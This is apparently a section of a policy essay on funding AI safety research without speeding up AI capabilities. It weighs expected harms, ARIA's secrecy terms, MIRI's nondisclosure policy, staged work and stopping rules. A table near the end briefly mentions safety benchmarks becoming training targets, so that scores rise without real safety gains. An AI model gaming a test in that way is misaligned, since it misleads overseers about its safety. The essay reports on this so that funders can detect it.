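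Critics of subtracting the harm can fairly object that the numbers are too uncertain. When the harm per week could plausibly be −1 or 13, a net value of 0.78 suggests a precision that nobody has. But leaving the harm out is the same as setting it to zero, which is also a guess. An assessor who thinks there is an 80% chance that a week does 1 basis point of harm and a 20% chance that it does 1 basis point of good should use the average, 0.6 basis points of harm. The benefits are no easier to measure. Nobody can check that full success would cut the risk by 100 basis points, and people who accept that figure have little reason to reject a rough estimate of the harm.

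A range of answers is more honest than a single one, because the result depends on how long the speed-up is. In the worked case, with a four-week speed-up, the project breaks even if each week does 1.49 basis points of harm. The break-even figure falls to 0.74 for eight weeks and 0.37 for sixteen. Someone who thinks a week probably does about 0.5 basis points of harm can be fairly comfortable with the project if the speed-up is four weeks. If it is eight weeks, a modest error would reverse the decision.

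Other critics think the harm is real but too small to matter, and for most safety research they are probably right. If the invented moonshot sped up AI capabilities by only four days, about what Christiano guessed for his own early work, the expected harm would be 0.11 basis points, or about 5% of the project's gross value. The other estimates are uncertain by much more than 5%, so spending weeks calculating the harm would make no sense. As a rule of thumb for this project, the harm stays below a tenth of the gross value until the speed-up reaches about 1.2 weeks.

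A moonshot is more likely than ordinary research to exceed that limit, because funders choose moonshots for their chance of discovering something that nobody else has. Large AI companies would notice a working theory of how the brain learns, but may barely notice another small improvement to a method they already use.

### A high bar instead of a sum

Conjecture would not decide by simply subtracting a project's expected harm from its expected benefit. It holds that if someone puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10%, they should see speeding up public progress towards AGI as obviously bad. It accepts that there may be exceptions, as there are to the rule against stealing, but says people normally demand far better evidence before they accept one. It says the case for speeding up AI "should be overwhelming".

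Conjecture distrusts ordinary arguments for capability work for two main reasons. First, the work brings investment, prestige and publications, so many clever people are looking for reasons to do it, and few are paid to look for the flaws. Second, any group can go ahead without asking the others. Suppose ten groups independently consider a project that would do harm on balance, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would do good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

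It adds that researchers have no good theory of which capabilities are safe in which models. A capability that is harmless in one model may be dangerous in the next, and developers who already know about it will build it in earlier. The harm per week therefore depends on which capability leaks, and a single average could hide this.

A funder can't apply "overwhelming" without putting a number on it. For example, a funder could require the gross benefit to be at least five times the expected harm. The invented moonshot would then pass only if it sped up AI capabilities by less than about 2.4 weeks, compared with 11.9 weeks under simple subtraction. A margin like this is a sensible correction when the people supplying the estimates want the project to go ahead.

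The high bar can also exclude worthwhile projects, a drawback Conjecture says little about. A funder who demands a factor of five would reject the project at four weeks and, if the estimates were sound, give up an expected 1.58 basis points of safety. The more likely a catastrophe is, the more a funder needs research that might prevent it. The margin should therefore depend on how biased the estimates are likely to be, and a funder with independent estimates can use a smaller margin.

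### Whether funders can recognise a good trade

Benson-Tilsen doubts better estimates would be enough, because funders have misjudged such trades before. He compares funders to buyers on a used-car lot who should go elsewhere because they can't tell which car is the good deal. He thinks examining a particular proposal helps, but that funders should still give heavy weight to their poor record.

Byrnes wants funders to judge each argument. He says that rejecting every such proposal is like ignoring all warnings of disaster because earlier prophecies of the apocalypse were wrong. Benson-Tilsen replies that ignoring such warnings is a fairly rational default, and that the person giving the warning has to argue well enough to overcome it. Byrnes thinks the penalty for speeding up AI should be "high but not infinite". He believes every plan he knows of will probably fail, so he wants funders to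 look for the least bad one. He regrets that even his favourite brain-mapping project might speed up AI, but considers the chance low enough to accept.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't treat the harm as infinite either. He would allow research that gives better access to the brain if there were a good way to use that access to make people more intelligent.

How much the poor record should count depends on how often proposals are good and how often funders judge them correctly. Suppose 20 proposals in 100 are good trades. A good one gains 1.5 basis points on average and a bad one loses 1. The results for funders of different ability would be:

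| Funder judges correctly | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 14 | 24 | −3 |
| 80% of the time | 16 | 16 | +8 |
| 90% of the time | 18 | 8 | +19 |

The funder who is right 70% of the time should follow Benson-Tilsen's advice and spend the money elsewhere, even though its judgment is better than chance. The other two funders should follow Byrnes. A funder can roughly estimate its accuracy by asking outsiders to review its old grants and what became of the projects it turned down.

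Byrnes gives some of the best evidence for distrust. He describes people who sincerely want to make AI safer but, in his opinion, only speed it up, and compares them to environmentalists who harm the environment by opposing nuclear power. One of them trained in a programme for safety researchers and now works at a non-profit nominally focused on safety, where he is trying to invent a more powerful kind of AI. If Byrnes is right about him, a funder can infer very little about the likely harm from a researcher's good intentions or safety-minded employer.

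### What funders ask about spillovers

Coefficient Giving asks how much damage a misguided project could do, a question broad enough to cover spillovers. ARIA came closer to the formula with its cancelled machine-learning award, because it required applicants to submit forecasts that contain most of what an assessor needs to estimate the speed-up. But a funder that wants to help AI companies improve their models, as ARIA does with its verification toolkit, would count at least some of the capability gain as a benefit.

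Nielsen reports that funding decisions increasingly depend on whether a technology counts as protective, and worries that funders could create more problems than they solve. Brain–computer interfaces, for example, could help humans keep up with superintelligent machines, but a company or government could also use them to influence people's thoughts. Two funders could give the same project opposite signs in the formula without noticing that the sign was disputed.

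Nielsen suggests detailed historical studies of which technologies had surprisingly good or bad effects, and wonders whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could help evaluate risks. A market could not easily estimate the harm per week, because nobody could settle the bet, but it could estimate some other inputs, such as the chance that a rival group will publish the same result within two years.

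## Limiting what leaks from a project that goes ahead

A funder who decides to back a project can still reduce how much it speeds up AI capabilities. The options come up in roughly this order: leaving out the component AI developers would find most useful, doing the safety-specific work first, restricting publication, securing the work against leaks, and agreeing in advance when to stop. Changing the plan is usually safer than guarding the results, because nobody can leak an advance the team never made.

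### Changing the plan

A team can leave out a component if somebody else will supply it or if the rest of the project works without it. For example, a team building a gatekeeper could use an ordinary language model as its planner and spend its money on the safety specification. The system would probably perform worse than one with a specially trained planner, so fewer companies would want it. That would have been a serious drawback for ARIA, which hoped to show that AI with proven safety could compete commercially.

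This approach fails when the project needs the component. AI developers would gain little from a brain emulation without learning rules, but the emulation also couldn't form lasting memories. The benefit can also disappear if the funder spends the money on something else that developers want, as ARIA did when it moved the £18 million from its cancelled award to its open toolkit.

Changing the order of the work can help even more. Suppose the invented moonshot from the worked case, with its 2% chance of full success, has a capability part with a 40% chance of working and a safety part with an independent 5% chance (0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02). Starting with the capability part creates a 40% chance of a spillover. Starting with the safety part, and going on only if it works, lowers that chance to 2%, and any spillover would come with the safety benefit.

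With a speed-up of eight weeks, the expected harm falls from 1.6 basis points to 0.08. Even if the project loses the 0.38 basis points that partial success was worth, its net value rises from 0.78 to 1.92.

However, the team must be able to test the safety part by itself. Christiano's team wanted to study debate between AI systems, but had to get simpler training on human feedback working first. ARIA told applicants not to tackle its four objectives in sequence. A gatekeeper team could still test its safety specification on a single electrical substation, using a world model that engineers wrote by hand. Such a test might miss problems that appear only in a whole grid. If the test is easy to pass, the team will also be tempted to declare success and move on, so outsiders should judge the result.

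### ARIA's terms for publication and security

Some projects can't avoid producing something that developers could use, and the funder then has to control where it goes. ARIA faced this problem with its machine-learning award. It expected the technology, if it worked, to bring substantial risks of misuse, and it wanted to prevent an irreversible leak. It set four main conditions in 2025, each of which has a weakness:

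| Condition | What it guards against | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A non-profit host | Owners who want to sell the results | The host shares staff or money with a company |
| A board whose sole mission is to make decisions about the technology serve humanity | Managers who put growth or prestige first | Board members learn only what managers tell them |
| A review before releasing papers, licences, model weights or access to models | Publishing out of habit | Reviewers can't foresee later uses |
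| Security against leaks of model weights and "concrete algorithmic ideas" | Theft and careless sharing | People who leave remember the ideas |

A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are easier to guard than the idea behind it, which may fit on one page. If the weights take up a terabyte and outgoing traffic is limited to one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy them, which gives the security staff time to notice.

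ARIA excluded companies and universities as direct hosts because it didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. Either could still create an affiliated non-profit with its own board and legal structure. ARIA suggested that leading AI companies might do so, and its examples of acceptable ties included shared staff, financial support and licensing agreements. The affiliate option was probably the biggest gap in the terms, because engineers who worked for both organisations would take what they learned at the non-profit back to the parent company.

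ARIA did try to close other gaps. Applicants had to explain how they would stop later managers from changing important features of the organisation, such as its non-profit status, and how they would prevent its inventions from passing to someone else through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence. Another team in the programme would test how the organisation decided what to release. Applicants could write up to 40 pages on these organisational questions and up to 10 on the technical ones.

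ARIA became less definite about secrecy. In its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, it expected the organisation to protect most of its patentable inventions as trade secrets rather than with patents, which describe inventions publicly, and to keep much of its research private by default. By June 2025, ARIA had no requirements for intellectual property and asked applicants to propose their own.

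The terms were demanding. For a two-year project, the winner would have had to build a secure organisation, recruit leading researchers and find at least £3.6 million from other sources. Nobody knows whether the terms would have worked, because ARIA cancelled the selection before choosing a winner.

### What happened when MIRI stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that works on alignment, has a longer record of secrecy. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced in *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually for a particular safety benefit. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small corrections. It wanted a method whose results people could understand and align.

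Soares couldn't tell whether success would also help AI developers, and he used two comparisons to explain why. The first is interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower limits instead of single numbers. If a room is 2.9 to 3.1 metres long and 1.9 to 2.1 metres wide, its area is between 5.51 and 6.51 square metres. The method shows how large an error could be but doesn't make any calculation faster, so MIRI could safely publish an alignment result like it.

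Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. An alignment result like that could lead to more powerful AI years later. Soares thought it was very hard to predict what a new idea would lead to, so he favoured delaying publication, perhaps for a very long time.

He also expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's own research. Its researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. They would also spend less time explaining half-finished ideas to people who had little use for them. But MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get outside criticism, help other safety groups and persuade donors. Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial but smaller than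 the gain.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. At least one of the drawbacks he had predicted, harder fundraising, seems to have been bearable, because MIRI received about $6.4 million from donors that year. It has since made policy and communications its main focus.

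Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, welcomed MIRI's secrecy policy partly as an experiment, telling Axios that it would produce data about the consequences of secrecy (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). The policy has produced very little such data. Alignment researchers who published freely didn't solve the alignment problem either, so MIRI's failure is weak evidence against secrecy. Outsiders also can't tell whether the unpublished work contained anything that AI developers would have wanted.

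Secrecy also makes it hard to hold a project to account. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader asked for basic facts about any projects too dangerous to describe, such as how many hours MIRI had spent on them and whether they were still going. A MIRI employee replied that people may overestimate how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that this fear wasn't why it hadn't published a complete list of its outputs and spending. A funder could require grantees to report such facts, since knowing how many hours went into a secret project would be of little use to a developer.

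#### The logical induction paper

MIRI had worried about spillovers before 2018, including from its paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure the idea wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. In 2018 Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using it.

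Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, said that with hindsight he had changed his mind and that MIRI probably shouldn't have published it. He didn't name any harm the paper had done, but he had come to oppose almost any research that might noticeably speed up AI.

MIRI's review and Benson-Tilsen's later verdict probably differ more about how much risk to accept than about what the paper contains. A funder and a team can have the same disagreement, so they should agree on a standard before the team has a result it is proud of. If they are unsure, waiting keeps both options open, because they can't take back a publication. However, Soares acknowledged that waiting leaves other safety researchers less time to build on the result and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

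#### Sharing with a few groups

Teams can also share their results only with a small circle. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* encourages researchers who study the internal workings of AI models to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance capabilities, but to share it freely within a network of people who promise not to use it for that purpose. ARIA had planned something similar with partner organisations abroad.

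A larger network brings more criticism but also more chances of a leak. If each group has a 2% chance per year of leaking a result, one group has about a 10% chance of leaking it within five years. With ten groups, the chance that at least one leaks it in that time is about 64%.

### Sealing a whole project

The strictest option is to keep everything secret until the project succeeds. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is implausible for brain emulation because people move elsewhere, tools spread, and news that something works guides others.

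Staff turnover alone would be a serious problem. By Schons's guesses, the first human emulation is at least about 20 years away. If a project employs 100 people and a tenth of them leave each year, it will have 200 former employees after 20 years, many of whom will know which approaches worked.

The tools are dangerous even without the project's data. A team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, and so can anyone else who gets hold of its methods. Ordinary neuroscientists would want to buy or imitate many of those methods.

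Even if a project leaks nothing else, news of its success can spread. A company that heard of a working mouse emulation would have a much better reason to spend $1 billion building its own. The project would find it hard to keep this news secret because it would need to show its funders some progress.

These are good reasons to expect a leak eventually, but a late leak does less harm than immediate publication. If a team discovers how neurons learn in 2034 and the secret gets out in 2037, secrecy may have delayed AI developers by three years. The delay is shorter if someone else makes the same discovery before the leak, so secrecy is most valuable for results that few others are looking for. Secrecy is also much easier to keep in a small project. With the same turnover, a three-year project with ten staff would have only three former employees.

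#### The cost of too little criticism

Secrecy may also cause a project to fail. Benson-Tilsen argues that a small group working on alignment will probably find the problem too hard if it keeps its ideas to itself. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* points out that people who know they will publish put more effort into making their findings robust, and that other researchers can then engage with those findings.

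Soares thinks isolation can help early in a science, when researchers are developing a new way of thinking and would otherwise keep translating it into familiar terms. That may be true of theory, but the argument is less convincing for brain emulation, which depends on a huge number of measurements that someone outside the project should check.

Even a modest loss of criticism can outweigh the benefit of secrecy. In the worked case with a speed-up of four weeks, the expected harm is 0.8 basis points, so secrecy that halves the harm saves 0.4. Each percentage point of the chance of full success is worth about 1 basis point, so secrecy does more harm than good if it lowers that chance from 2% to less than about 1.6%. A funder can limit the damage by paying a few outside experts to criticise the work in confidence, although each of them might leak it.

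### Agreeing when to stop

Funders can easily overlook the option of stopping. Dalrymple told ARIA that he hadn't thought of abandoning the machine-learning award so close to the deadline until a colleague suggested it. The winner would have had to report its progress every quarter, but ARIA didn't ask applicants how much spillover should end the project.

A good stopping condition depends on something both sides can measure, such as the comparison with ready-made tools that ARIA required. For instance, work on planning might have to stop if the planner did 20% better than ready-made tools while the team could verify fewer than half of its plans. The team would then have to improve verification before making the planner stronger.

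Such a rule will sometimes stop a good project that was about to solve its problem. It also gives the team a reason to choose tests that make its work look good, so somebody else should run the testing. The rule fails if another funder takes over the work, or if the dangerous result is already public when the team reaches the limit.

Stopping a project can cause leaks, because people who know its results may leave for other jobs. When MIRI gave up its main project in 2020, some of its staff left. A funder should set aside money for closing the project, including salaries for the people with the most sensitive knowledge while they look for other safety work. The agreement should also name who will look after the unpublished results.

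### Signs that spillover is happening

A funder can't rely on a team's own description of its work to reveal a spillover. Byrnes notes that researchers who are trying to invent more powerful kinds of AI already describe their work with words such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability", and he thinks most of them are sincere. What other people do with the results is better evidence:

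| Sign | What to find out | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers adopt the project's tools | Whether they use them to train more capable models or to make existing ones safer | Hold back new features that mainly help training, unless developers can get them elsewhere |
| Papers on more powerful AI cite the project | Whether the new work depended on it | Revise the estimated speed-up and review similar results more strictly |
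| Staff leave to found or join capability companies | Which unpublished results they knew | Assume the company knows those results, and limit access to the rest |
| A safety benchmark becomes a training target | Whether behaviour improves on tests that developers haven't seen | Switch to private tests and stop counting higher scores as safety progress |
| Capability results arrive faster than safety results | Whether the safety part is stuck | Pause the capability part |

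Each sign can be a false alarm. For example, Hyena Hierarchy, a language model design that aims to process long texts with less computation, is well-known capability research that cites interpretability work, including some of Anthropic's. The interpretability work may have supplied a crucial idea, or it may only have helped to explain the new design. The funder could ask the designers, or check whether similar designs appeared that didn't cite that work.

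Adoption is also an ambiguous sign when the funder wants it, as ARIA does with its toolkit. ARIA could still decide in advance what would worry it, such as evidence that training on verified programs makes models much better at ordinary programming.

When employees leave for a capability company, keeping what they knew secret may no longer help much. If the company can already use a result, hiding it only puts safety researchers further behind. The team could share that result with safety researchers and still protect anything the former employees didn't know.

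The signs may come too late to prevent harm from the result that caused them. AlphaProof succeeded eleven years after the first version of Lean, long after an ordinary grant would have ended. A funder can keep watching after the grant ends with little effort, and use what it learns to decide which later results to release and which similar projects to support.

A team should relax its precautions if a competitor publishes the result the team has been hiding, because continued secrecy would deprive the team of outside criticism and recruits without delaying anyone. The team should then publish whatever would help safety researchers, after checking that its version doesn't give developers something the competitor left out.
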